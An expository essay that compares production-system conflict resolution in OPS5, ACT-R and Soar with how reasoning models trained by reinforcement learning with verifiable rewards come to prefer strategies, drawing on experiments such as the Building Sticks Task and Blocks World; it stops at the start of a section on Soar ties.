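# Production-rule conflict resolution as a model of how reasoning models choose strategies

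## Choosing among rules, and choosing among reasoning moves

Conflict resolution is how a rule-based program picks one rule to act on when several apply at once. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology have studied it since the 1970s. At first they wrote an order of preference into the program by hand, and later they built programs that learn the order from experience.

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length before answering, face much the same kind of choice. Partway through a mathematics problem, such a model can check its last result, go back and try something else, write a short program, or continue. Each of these is a move, a single step of reasoning. Several moves make up a strategy, a whole approach to a problem. In training, the model learns a selection policy, a tendency to choose one move or strategy over others in a given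 context. This policy is distinct from the model's skill, which is how well it carries out a move once it has started.

The older work on production rules offers a way to separate choosing a strategy from skill in carrying it out. This distinction is relevant to why a model's choice of strategy can break when an irrelevant detail changes, what transfers from one kind of training problem to another, and how an auditor could test the choice by itself. Treating a reasoning model as if it resolves conflicts among rules is an interpretation that combines separate lines of work in cognitive science and machine learning, and it fits badly in places.

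### Rules, working memory and the cycle

A production system is a program that consists entirely of if-then rules, called productions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Emil Post, a logician who in 1943 described logical systems as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A set of such rules determines only which strings a program could reach from a starting point. An algorithm also needs a way to decide which rule to apply first, and the mathematician Andrey Markov provided one by putting the rules in a priority list.

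Sumers and colleagues give an example of a three-rule program that divides by five. The input is a row of strokes, and an asterisk separates the quotient on its left from the remainder on its right. The first rule replaces an asterisk and five strokes with one stroke and an asterisk. The second halts the program when it finds an asterisk. The third inserts the asterisk and matters only at the start of the run. Eleven strokes become two strokes, an asterisk and one stroke, which means 2 remainder 1. If the first two rules swap places, the program halts as soon as the asterisk is inserted and gives a quotient of zero, even though the rules themselves are unchanged.

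Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wanted a formalism for human problem solving, extended the rules from strings to goals and facts about the world. In a toy thermostat from their 1972 book, one rule turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the temperature is below 32. At 20 degrees with the furnace off, both conditions hold. The two rules then form the conflict set, all the rules whose conditions match at a given moment, and the program needs a way to choose between them.

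From 1975 a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed a family of languages, called OPS, for writing such programs. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, describes the version that became best known. A working memory holds the current facts. Each fact carries a time tag, a number that goes up with every addition or change, so a higher tag means a newer fact. A separate production memory holds the rules. The interpreter, the program that runs the rules, repeats three steps:

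1. Match: find every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy.
2. Conflict resolution: select one of them, or stop if there are none.
3. Act: carry out the selected rule's actions, which usually change working memory.

The next match may turn up different rules because the facts have changed. In OPS5, the order of events comes entirely from matching and selecting, whereas an ordinary program runs its statements in sequence except where loops and subroutine calls redirect it. Strictly, each member of OPS5's conflict set is a rule paired with the particular facts that satisfy it, so a rule for finding a red block enters the set five times if working memory holds five red blocks.

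### Three matching rules

Suppose an OPS5 program for school algebra has two facts in working memory. Fact 1 is an active goal, to solve 3x + 5 = 26. Fact 2, the newer one, is a proposed answer, the whole number 7. Three rules match:

- *Press on*: if there is an active goal, write another line of algebra.
- *Reread*: if there is a proposed answer, look over the working for slips.
- *Substitute*: if there is a proposed answer and it is a whole number, put it into the equation and record whether the two sides agree.

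OPS5's default procedure, LEX, applies its criteria in a fixed order. The first is refraction, which discards any rule that has already acted on the same facts. No rule has acted yet, so all three stay. LEX next applies recency, comparing the newest fact behind each rule. This eliminates *Press on*, which rests on fact 1, and leaves *Reread* and *Substitute* tied on fact 2. LEX then compares specificity, the number of tests in each rule's conditions. *Substitute* has two (the fact is an answer, and the answer is a whole number) and *Reread* has one, so *Substitute* acts. Three times 7 plus 5 is 26, so the check passes, and the program records this as fact 3. If the rules had still been tied, LEX would have chosen arbitrarily, whereas a later system called Soar would have set up a subgoal to break the tie.

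On the second cycle, the same three rules match again. Without refraction, *Substitute* would beat *Reread* on specificity every time, and the program would keep substituting 7 forever. Forgy notes that early production systems did fall into loops of this kind. With refraction, *Reread* acts next, followed by *Press on*, which writes more algebra for a problem that is already solved.

A fourth rule fixes the problem. If a check has passed and the goal is active, it marks the goal satisfied and halts. One of its conditions matches fact 3, the newest in memory, so recency puts it ahead of the others on the second cycle, and the programmer doesn't have to change the three old rules. The main advantage Forgy reports for OPS5's ordering is that programmers can add rules to an existing set like this and have the new ones fire at the right time.

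Refraction also allows some repetition, because two facts count as the same only if their time tags are equal. If a later step changes the answer from 7 to 8, the new answer gets a new tag and *Substitute* can act on it.

Recency keeps a program working on the subtask it has just begun, rather than on leftovers of earlier ones. A second procedure, MEA, strengthens this by first comparing the facts that match each rule's first condition, where programmers usually put the goal. A more specific rule applies in fewer situations, so it is more likely to suit the ones where it does apply. The manual refers readers to a 1978 chapter on conflict resolution strategies by McDermott and Forgy for a fuller defense. They argue that systems that have to grow while meeting many competing and sometimes unexpected demands need a different kind of support from their interpreters than systems that can be hand-crafted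 for a narrow setting.

None of these criteria depends on how well a rule has worked before. *Substitute* wins because it is specific and the facts it matches are new, whether or not substitution has ever caught a mistake. A programmer who dislikes the resulting behavior has to rewrite the conditions.

### Acquiring rules and ordering them

When a learning procedure replaces the programmer, it has to form complex rules out of simpler ones and decide which rule to fire when. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's *Reinforcement Learning for Production-based Cognitive Models* separates these two problems, calling them rule acquisition and rule ordering. The paper uses ACT-R, a production system that psychologists use as a model of the human mind. ACT-R acquires rules by compiling new ones from old ones, and orders them by each rule's utility, a number that estimates how well using the rule turns out.

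Brasoveanu and Dotlačil take up ordering, the easier of the two, and treat it as reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and adjusts toward those that bring more reward. Here the actions are the rules. Their task is lexical decision, in which a participant sees a string of letters on a screen and presses J if it is a word and F if it is not. Four rules are enough for this task: one looks the string up in memory, one presses J after a successful lookup, one presses F after a failed lookup, and one ends the task when the screen reads FINISHED. In the original program, each rule also had a condition on the current goal, and those conditions forced the right order. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil deleted them, so the lookup rule and the J rule both match when "elephant" is on the screen and has just been retrieved from memory.

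To recover the order they used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for every pair of a state s and an action a. After each action it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracketed term is the gap between the table's prediction and the estimate from the latest step. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The program earned 1 for finishing the task and lost 0.15 for each rule it fired, plus an amount for the time that passed. It could also wait without firing a rule and lose only the amount for time.

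A perfect run on a single word fires three rules but takes 12 decisions, because the program must also choose to wait while its simulated eyes, memory and hands finish. In a simulation of 15,000 runs, it settled at about 12 steps after about 5,000 runs. The final table favored the right rule, or waiting, in each state, so the program had recovered the order that the deleted conditions used to impose. Versions with two and four strings, which need 18 and 34 decisions, took longer to learn and gave noisier results.

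Five thousand runs is a lot of practice for a task with four rules, all supplied by hand, and the researchers leave realistic tasks to future work. But the experiment does isolate the source of the improvement, which came entirely from how the rules were ordered, because what each rule did when it fired never changed.

### How a reasoning model learns its preferences

A reasoning model starts as a base model, a language model trained to predict text. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network gives every possible next token a score. A softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses these to draw a token at random. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favor the top-scoring token more strongly. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give chances of about 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 1, and about 87, 12 and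 2 percent at 0.5.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which means training on problems whose answers a program can check. The vocabulary of states, actions, rewards and policies is the one Q-learning uses, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, extends it from lookup tables to objectives that depend on a verifier. The bookkeeping is different, however. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. A checker gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt i:

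advantage of attempt i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It applies that single number to every token in the attempt. A positive advantage makes each token more probable in the context where it occurred, and a negative one makes it less probable. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change the model.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and checks its result in four of them. Three of the attempts with a check reach the right answer, and one of the attempts without a check does. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for attempts with a check and −0.5 for those without. The update therefore tends to make checking more probable, even though the training program has no definition of a check and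 no labels for the tokens that belong to one.

The normalization also gives rare successes extra weight. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, while each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Training on a problem also cannot reinforce a move that the model never tries on it.

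This scheme gives every step in an attempt the same credit. It rewards a pointless detour as much as the recovery from it when the attempt succeeds, and it penalizes a sound check when the attempt fails for some other reason. Over many problems these errors should average out, provided that useful moves appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones. But the scheme also reinforces habits that merely accompany success. Q-learning instead estimates a value for each step, which was feasible for a word task with a handful of states but is much harder when each state consists of thousands of words of reasoning.

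### One attempt or many

The usual measure of what this training achieves is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. A companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10 percent, its pass@10 is 65 percent, and its pass@50 is above 99 percent. Researchers estimate these rates by sampling a fixed number of attempts and counting the correct ones. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain neither, so the estimated pass@5 is 196/252, or 78 percent.

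At large k, average pass@k over a set of problems measures coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage and pass@1 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 30 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. Its average pass@1 is 17.5 percent and its average pass@100 is over 99 percent. If training raises the solve rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45 percent while average pass@100 falls to 50 percent.

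This gives a rough way to apply the distinction between ordering and acquiring to language models. If a trained model solves only problems that its base model could already solve given enough tries, training may have only reordered strategies the base model already had. If the trained model solves new problems at large k, that suggests acquisition. Neither inference is safe by itself. When answers are short, a base model can guess some of them correctly in a few hundred attempts, which inflates its coverage. Pass@1 can also rise because the model makes fewer arithmetic errors, even if its preference among strategies hasn't changed.

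### The correspondence and its limits

The proposed matches between the two kinds of system are these:

| Production system | Reasoning model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The problem and the text so far | The text has no fixed format, and old material stays in it |
| Rule | Move, such as checking or backtracking | Nobody wrote the moves down, and a researcher has to decide where each one begins and ends |
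| Conflict set | Plausible continuations at a point in the text | The set has no sharp edge, since every continuation has some probability |
| Utility of a rule | Learned preference for a move in that context | The network stores no such number, and researchers have to estimate it from samples |
| Reward | Checked final answer | One verdict covers every move in the attempt |

Sumers and colleagues made part of this comparison in 2023, before today's reasoning models, when they proposed that a language model is a probabilistic production system. Given a prompt X, the model in effect applies a rule that rewrites X as X followed by a continuation Y, and its weights assign a probability to each possible Y. In their account, prompting methods supply the control flow from outside. In self-critique, for example, a program calls the model once for an answer, again for a criticism of it, and a third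 time for a revision. A reasoning model trained by RLVR can produce the same sequence unprompted within one long attempt. In that case the model has learned the order of the moves, which the 2023 comparison did not have to explain.

More recent work has mostly followed the outside route. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compare ten historical architectures, including ACT-R and Soar, with systems available up to July 2026. They focus on the software around a model, meaning its memory stores, tools, schedulers and recovery routines. They find that this software has adopted much of what the old architectures contained, but unevenly, and often through independent invention. The systems they reviewed still lack some combinations, including one that ties the accessibility of a memory to retrieval time and to the utility of actions, as ACT-R does.

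They also require more of such claims than a shared noun or a similar diagram. The parts and the control links between them must correspond, and at least one property must carry over from one system to the other. The table above partly meets this standard. Its parts correspond, and in both columns reward changes later choices. The control link from matching to selecting to acting is the weak point, because nobody can identify those three stages in a network.

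In OPS5, the command *cs* prints the current conflict set, *excise* deletes a named rule and leaves the rest unchanged, and *back* rewinds the program by up to 32 cycles. Only *back* has an easy equivalent for a language model, since a researcher can cut an attempt off at any point and sample new continuations from there. To approximate *cs*, the researcher has to sample many continuations and sort them into kinds of move, and the result depends on how they are sorted. *Excise* has no close equivalent. Sumers and colleagues consider this opacity the main disadvantage of language models compared with production systems, since language models have billions of uninterpretable parameters instead of legible rules.

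A language model has no separate matcher. OPS5 first finds which rules apply and then ranks them, so an unsuitable action comes from either a condition that matched when it should not have or a bad ranking. A language model's probabilities combine matching and ranking. If a model starts a proof by induction where induction cannot work, an observer cannot tell from its output alone whether it misread the problem or has a general leaning toward induction. Ordinary sampling also lacks anything like refraction, so a model may repeat the same check on the same unchanged result several times.

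The most important mismatch is that raising a rule's utility in ACT-R does not change the rule's action, whereas an RLVR update changes weights that the model uses both to start a check and to carry it out. A model that checks more often after training may therefore also check better or worse. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil could credit their whole improvement to ordering because they had held the rules fixed. A reasoning model's higher score after training could come from better choices, better execution, or both, and separating them takes an experiment that holds one constant while varying the other.

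## The Building Sticks Task: how people learn which strategy to prefer

The Building Sticks Task is a puzzle that psychologists use to study how people come to prefer one strategy over another. A screen shows a target stick and three building sticks of different lengths. The solver has to make a stick as long as the target by adding and subtracting the building sticks, using each as often as needed. The solver can use the undershoot strategy, which starts with a stick shorter than the target and adds to it, or the overshoot strategy, which starts with a longer stick and cuts it down. The first move shows which strategy the solver has picked, so a researcher can record the choice without asking.

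Suppose the target is 17 units long and the building sticks are 4, 10 and 25. Overshoot works because 25 − 4 − 4 = 17, but undershoot misses, going from 10 to 14 to 18. Shortening the two longer sticks to 9 and 24 makes a puzzle that looks the same on a screen with no ruler, but now undershoot works (9 + 4 + 4 = 17) and overshoot misses, going from 24 to 20 to 16.

Lovett and Anderson (1995) built an experiment on this fact in *Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies*. They made three versions of every problem, one solvable by undershoot, one by overshoot and one by neither. The building sticks differed by only one or two pixels between versions. Their program switched between versions with set probabilities, so they could control how often each strategy succeeded, and none of the students noticed the switching. A tutorial had already shown the students both strategies,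 so a shift in their first moves over the session mostly reflects a change in preference rather than skill.

### Two rules in competition

In ACT-R, each strategy is a single production rule. Both rules match at the start of every problem, so both enter the conflict set, and ACT-R picks the one with the higher utility at that moment. Older versions of ACT-R computed utility as

U = PG − C + noise

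P is the share of the rule's past uses that ended in success. C is the average time from using the rule to the end of the attempt. G is the value of the goal in seconds, roughly how long a person would be willing to spend on it. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, say G is usually set to 20 seconds.

Fu and Anderson (2004), in *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R*, work through one update. A rule has succeeded once and failed once, with a total effort of 0.5 seconds, so P is 0.5, C is 0.25 and, before noise, U is 9.75. The rule then fires again and succeeds after 0.1 seconds. P rises to 0.67, C falls to 0.2, and U rises to 13.13.

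G sets how much accuracy counts against speed. For example, a careful strategy might succeed 90 percent of the time and take 6 seconds, while a quick one succeeds 60 percent of the time and takes 1 second. When G is 20, the careful strategy has the higher utility, 12 to 11. Lowering G to 10 gives the quick strategy the higher utility, 5 to 3.

The same quantities determine when ACT-R abandons a goal. If no matching rule has a utility above zero, it drops the current goal and returns to the one above. A subgoal is worth less than the goal it serves, because finishing it does not guarantee success and more work will follow. *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R* (Rudin and Duek, 2015), a handout that reproduces pages from a 1998 book on the architecture, gives an example in which the main goal is worth 18 seconds. Finishing the subgoal leaves a two-thirds chance of achieving the main goal and 3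 more seconds of work, so the subgoal is worth 2/3 × 18 − 3 = 9 seconds. ACT-R is therefore quicker to drop a subgoal that lies several uncertain steps below the main goal.

Without noise, the rule with the higher utility would win every time, and a good rule that failed early by bad luck might never get another chance. ACT-R therefore adds a random number to each utility. The number comes from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, with a spread of s. The chance of choosing rule i is then approximately

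exp(U_i / (√2·s)) / Σ_j exp(U_j / (√2·s))

where the sum runs over all the rules in the conflict set. This is a softmax with a temperature of √2·s.

### Matching and overmatching

Lovett and Anderson gave 90 problems to each of 68 students. For some students, the better strategy worked on 80 percent of problems and the other on 20 percent. For others, the rates were 60 and 40 percent. In the complementary conditions, the second strategy worked whenever the first failed. In the non-complementary conditions, the second strategy worked only at its usual rate, so some problems had no solution.

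The researchers wanted to know whether the students would show probability matching, a common result in experiments where people repeatedly guess which of two events will happen next. If one event occurs 80 percent of the time, people tend to guess it about 80 percent of the time. This is a poor policy because someone who does this is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of trials, while someone who always guesses the likelier event is right on 80 percent.

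Matching is harder to define when some problems have no solution, because the successes a student sees depend on which strategy the student tries first. Lovett and Anderson used the matching law, which predicts that the ratio of choices will equal the ratio of experienced successes. Let a be the share of problems on which a student in the non-complementary 80/20 condition tries the better strategy first. That strategy solves 80 percent of the problems on which it goes first and 64 percent of those on which it goes second (the other strategy fails 80 percent of the time, and the better one then solves 80 percent of those). The weaker strategy solves 20 percent when it goes first and 4 percent when it goes second. The law requires

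a / (1 − a) = [0.80a + 0.64(1 − a)] / [0.04a + 0.20(1 − a)]

The squared terms cancel, leaving 0.68a = 0.64, so a is about 0.94. The same calculation for the 60/40 condition gives about 0.69.

| Condition | Success rates | If the first strategy fails | Matching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary, high | 80/20 | The other always works | 0.80 |
| Complementary, low | 60/40 | The other always works | 0.60 |
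| Non-complementary, high | 80/20 | The other works at its own rate | 0.94 |
| Non-complementary, low | 60/40 | The other works at its own rate | 0.69 |

The group averages settled close to all four values, but most individual students overmatched, choosing the better strategy more often than its share of successes would predict. Six of them chose it on at least 43 of the last 45 problems. A student who was matching would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of doing this in the complementary 80/20 condition, and about a 5 in 100 million chance in the complementary 60/40 condition. The averages looked like matching because they mixed students with different tendencies.

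An ACT-R model can account for overmatching because it predicts only that people will favor the more successful rule, by an amount that depends on their experience and the noise. Lovett and Anderson's model estimated each strategy's chance of success from the student's own previous results and ignored cost. When they pooled trials with similar predictions, the model accounted for 99 percent of the variation in choices. For individual students over the last 45 problems, it accounted for 66 percent, only a modest improvement over the matching law's 60 percent, but its errors were not biased in one direction as the matching law's were. The researchers suspected that students also differed in how much a single success or failure affected them and in how much they valued experimenting.

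The choice rule also explains why the degree of matching varies between experiments. In a two-button guessing task from 1964, participants undermatched: the share of guesses rose by only about 0.72 for each unit of true probability. In a 1963 experiment with payment, they overmatched. Rudin and Duek's handout models such tasks with two rules that have the same conditions and costs and differ only in their chance of success. If button 1 is right with probability p, the formula reduces to

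chance of pressing button 1 = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2p)·G/t))

where t is the temperature. The 1998 book fixed t at 1 and fitted G to the 1963 data, getting 2.86 for unpaid participants and 4.66 for those who gained or lost 10 cents on each guess. For p = 0.7, these values predict that people will press the better button 76 and 87 percent of the time. The observed figures, which Fu and Anderson report, were 75 and 87 percent.

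The fit is close, but it does not establish why pay affected people's choices. Only the ratio of G to t enters the formula, so higher pay could have made people value the goal more (higher G) or made their choices less noisy (lower t), and the data cannot distinguish these. Fu and Anderson add that G was supposed to be a fixed property of the architecture, so it is awkward to change it whenever the payment changes.

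The fixed noise level also means that ACT-R models often make more errors than people or animals do late in an experiment, as Belavkin and Ritter (2004) note in *OPTIMIST*. One model of mice learning which of two doors to use matched the animals for five simulated days, then kept making mistakes after the mice had mostly stopped. Less noise would have improved the fit on the later days but worsened it on the earlier ones. Belavkin and Ritter proposed an algorithm in which the randomness of each rule shrinks as that rule succeeds, and in one comparison it raised the share of variation explained from 85 to 93 percent.

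### Blocks World: when every attempt succeeds

A more serious problem with PG − C appeared in a task called Blocks World. *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy* (Gray, Schoelles and Sims, 2004) described an experiment in which people copied a pattern of eight colored blocks from one window on a screen to another. A gray cover hid the pattern, and people had to move the cursor onto it to see the pattern. The cover lifted at once for one group, after 0.4 seconds for another and after 3.2 seconds for a third, with 18 people in each. People could look often and remember little each time, or look rarely and memorize several blocks at a time.

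In the second half of the session, people who faced the longest delay placed about 4.2 blocks after their first look, 1.84 more than people who faced no delay. Gray and colleagues tried to reproduce this with an ACT-R model that had eight competing rules, one for each number of blocks it could memorize per look, from one to eight. But by the 25th trial, the model was placing one block per look regardless of the delay.

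This happened because of how ACT-R counted success. Every round ended with at least one block in place, so every rule always succeeded and P stayed at 1 for all of them. The rules differed only in C, which measured how long a round took, regardless of how many blocks were placed. The one-block rule had the shortest rounds, so with the 3.2-second delay its utility after 48 trials was 5.3, compared with −9.5 for the eight-block rule, even though copying one block at a time meant waiting through the delay at least eight times.

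Gray and colleagues tried three other ways of counting and left the rest of the model unchanged. The first counted each placed block as one success, which turned C into time per block. This gave memorizing many blocks a low C, and the model placed too many at every delay. The second also counted a failure for each block the model memorized but did not place, so a rule that memorized eight blocks and placed three had a P of 3/8. But the failures also entered the denominator of C, so C was low for a round that ended early because the model had forgotten most of the blocks. The third kept the failures in P and removed them from C.

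| Counting scheme | Typical error, in blocks | Extra blocks placed at the longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R default | 2.26 | None |
| Placed blocks count as successes | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| Unplaced blocks also count as failures | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Unplaced blocks lower P but do not affect C | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| People | | 1.84 |

Even the best scheme reproduced less than half of the human shift, and Gray and colleagues did not consider the task adequately modeled. They suspected that the model's memory was too good. They also compared the schemes on the same data that had prompted the schemes, so the ranking is not an independent test. But the default scheme's failure does not depend on the ranking. The model had every strategy it needed and carried each one out in the same way under all four schemes. Under the default, it chose badly because its measure of success did not distinguish between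 placing one block and placing four.

### A later update: reward minus elapsed time

Fu and Anderson also objected that the old mechanism could learn only from outcomes that a modeler had labeled in advance as successes or failures. They cited an experiment in which participants played a physician choosing among three treatments. Each treatment's effectiveness varied from patient to patient around its own average, so no single result was clearly a success or a failure. Participants still learned to choose the best treatment on 63 to 86 percent of trials, depending on how much the treatments differed. Fu and Anderson fitted these choices with a rule that adjusts utility based on the difference between expected and received reward.

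ACT-R 6.0 adopted a simpler equation of the same kind:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth use, and α is the learning rate. R(n) is the reward minus the time since the rule acted. When a reward arrives, the equation updates the utility of every rule that has acted since the previous reward. The equation resembles the Q-learning update without the term that looks ahead to the next state. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) applied it to people playing a cooperative chase game and gave 0.2 as the default learning rate.

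If a rule has a utility of 10 and a learning rate of 0.2, and a reward of 20 arrives 2 seconds after it acts, then R is 18 and the utility rises to 10 + 0.2 × (18 − 10) = 11.6. If its only rival has a utility of 10, the choice formula with s = 1 gives the rule a probability of about 76 percent, up from 50. The probability is 91 percent with s = 0.5 and 59 percent with s = 3. If the same reward keeps arriving after the same delay, the utility climbs toward 18 in ever smaller steps.

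The earlier a rule acts before the reward, the less credit it gets. A rule that acted 6 seconds before the reward has an R of 14, and its utility rises only to 10.8. For a rule that acted 12 seconds before, R is 8 and the utility falls to 9.6, even though the attempt succeeded. This scheme discourages slow routes to an answer, unlike the uniform credit in the common version of RLVR, but it also favors the rules that acted last. In the Building Sticks Task, the first move usually decides whether an attempt will work, yet the rule behind the final move gets slightly more credit.

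The new equation alone does not solve the Blocks World problem. Suppose a one-block round takes 6 seconds and a four-block round takes 18. If every completed round earns a reward of 20, R is 14 for the one-block rule and 2 for the four-block rule, and the model will again learn to place one block at a time. If each placed block earns 10 instead, R is 4 and 22, and the preference reverses. *When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models* treats this as a general problem that modelers had overlooked. Modelers have to decide whether to give the reward after each subtask or at the end, whether to base it on speed or accuracy, and how large to make it. Developers who train reasoning models with RLVR face the same decisions.

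### Learning depends on what the solver notices

In all of these models, a researcher wrote the rules' conditions beforehand, and learning changed only the numbers attached to each rule. People have to work out for themselves which features of a problem matter. Marsha Lovett and Christian Schunn included this step in their theory, Represent-Construct-Choose-Learn, or RCCL (pronounced "recycle"). According to the theory, a solver represents the task by a few noticeable features, constructs strategies from those features, chooses among them by their success rates, and learns new rates from the results. If every available strategy does badly, the solver adds or drops features and starts again.

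People therefore learn success rates only for strategies built on features they have noticed. Lovett and Schunn (2000), in *The Importance of Frameworks for Directing Empirical Questions*, illustrate this with a task in which a person sees a green or blue square and then picks green or blue. Someone whose strategy is to match the square learns how often matching succeeds overall. If matching succeeds more often after one color than the other, this person will not learn that, because the strategy does not distinguish between the colors. Lovett and Schunn were replying to two critics who considered the theory too loose to yield specific predictions. They answered that RCCL is a framework for building models, not a model itself. They also reanalyzed the critics' data and found that some participants had abruptly changed their pattern of choices partway through, as a change of representation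 would predict.

In the Building Sticks Task, the most noticeable feature is which stick is closest in length to the target. People tend to start with that stick because it seems to bring them nearest to the goal. A solver who relies on this cue has rules such as "if the longer stick is much closer to the target, start with it." If the cue is right only half the time, RCCL predicts that the solver will discard it. That leaves a plain choice between overshoot and undershoot, and only then can the solver learn which works more often overall.

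*Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* (2025) repeated one of the two experiments behind the theory, which Lovett and Schunn published in 1999. The researchers recruited 144 students and analyzed 100, excluding the rest mainly for low accuracy on a separate memory test. Including the students with low accuracy did not change which results were statistically significant. In a two-by-two design, the length cue pointed to the correct strategy on either 80 or 50 percent of the training problems, and the better strategy solved either 70 or 50 percent of them. Each student solved 80 training problems. Before and after training, they made only the first move on 10 test problems, without learning whether it was right.

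All four of the original findings held up:

- Before training, students followed the length cue. Each step on a five-step scale of how strongly the cue favored a strategy multiplied the odds of choosing that strategy by 2.8.
- Students learned the overall success rates. The 70/30 and 50/50 groups did not differ before training, but afterward the odds of choosing the better strategy were about 1.6 times as high in the 70/30 groups.
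- Students relied less on the cue when it was uninformative. Asked how they had chosen, 45 percent of those students mentioned length, against 69 percent of those for whom the cue was useful.
- Choices shifted more from one block of training to the next when neither the cue nor the overall rates helped. On the researchers' measure of change, this group averaged 0.71 and the others 0.58.

The third finding bears most directly on RCCL, but supports it only in part. If students had discarded the cue, it should have stopped affecting them. Yet in the group with an uninformative cue and a 70/30 split, each step on the cue scale still raised the odds of choosing the favored strategy by a factor of about 1.6 after training. The individual results formed a single cluster, rather than one for students who had dropped the cue and another for those who had kept it, so most students seem to have given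 the cue less weight without dropping it. The fourth finding is also open to question, because a fuller analysis linked the extra change to the uninformative cue alone, and the measure may not capture changes of representation.

The study also found that students who scored higher on tests of inductive reasoning and of attention control solved problems faster, at least partly because of how they searched after choosing a first move. The better reasoners repeated fewer failed sequences of moves on the same problem, and those with better attention control less often hit the six-move limit that forced a restart. Neither ability had a detectable effect on how strongly a student followed the length cue at the start.

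A rival theory, rational metareasoning, fits the gradual decline better. In this theory, people keep every feature and learn weights that link the features to each strategy's expected reward and cost, so a useless cue's weight can shrink toward zero without the cue being dropped. Xie and Moss (2024), in *Comparing Theories that Posit a Role for Task Features in Strategy Selection*, tested both theories on 259 people. Each person first solved 36 problems on which the length cue was always right, then 36 more, all with the same strategy, in one of four conditions: the cue now pointed the wrong way, was absent, was still right, or varied from problem to problem.

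The cue still influenced people's choices after training in which it was wrong or absent, although RCCL predicted that they would ignore it. People who had practiced only on problems with no cue also chose the newly successful strategy more often when the cue pointed against it. This contradicts rational metareasoning as Xie and Moss first interpreted it, which predicted that people would change their choices only on problems like the ones they had just practiced.

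Xie and Moss found that rational metareasoning matches the results more closely if relative length is one continuous feature rather than two, "closer to the long stick" and "closer to the short stick." A single weight then covers both cases, so experience with one kind of problem changes choices on the other. The theory does not specify which description is right, so its predictions about transfer depend on how the researcher defines the features.

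## Soar: what a system does when no rule wins

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework for building problem-solving programs. When several options remain tied, Soar treats the tie as a sign that the program is missing knowledge and turns the choice into a problem to solve. In the same situation, OPS5 picks an option arbitrarily and ACT-R uses random noise to break the tie.

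### Operators and preferences

OPS5 selects one matching rule to fire per cycle, whereas Soar fires every matching rule and chooses among operators, which are actions such as moving a block, adding two numbers or turning a robot. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that an ordinary production rule combines knowledge of when an action is possible, whether it is a good idea and how to carry it out. Soar puts these in separate rules, so a programmer can add a reason to avoid an operator without changing the rules that execute it.

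Each decision cycle has five phases:

1. Input: new information arrives in working memory.
2. Proposal: rules propose operators and state preferences among them, until no new rule matches.
3. Decision: a fixed procedure reads the preferences and tries to select one operator.
4. Application: rules carry out the selected operator.
5. Output: commands go to the outside world.

The manual for Soar defines these preferences:

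| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The operator is a candidate |
| Reject | The operator is not a candidate |
| Require, prohibit | Reaching the goal depends on selecting, or not selecting, this operator |
| Better, worse | One operator beats another |
| Best, worst | The operator beats, or loses to, any rival without the same mark |
| Indifferent | The operator is as good a choice as its rivals |
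| Numeric | A number that biases the choice among indifferent operators |

The decision procedure applies the preferences in a fixed order. A single required operator wins unless another rule prohibits it. Otherwise, the procedure collects the acceptable operators, removes the prohibited and rejected ones, and then removes any that are worse than another candidate. If some of the rest are marked best, it keeps only those. It then removes any marked worst, unless all of them are. If one operator is left, it wins. If several are left and all are mutually indifferent, Soar picks one at random or by their numeric preferences. If they are not all mutually indifferent, Soar reaches a tie impasse.

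Marking two operators indifferent therefore explicitly asserts that the choice between them doesn't matter. Soar reaches an impasse if the two are merely acceptable, but picks one at random if they are also marked indifferent. It doesn't treat indifference as transitive. If A is indifferent to B, and B to C, the three still tie unless a rule relates A to C.

Soar also reaches an impasse when rules rank A above B and B above A, when no rule proposes an operator, when requirements contradict each other, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator.

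### A tie from start to finish

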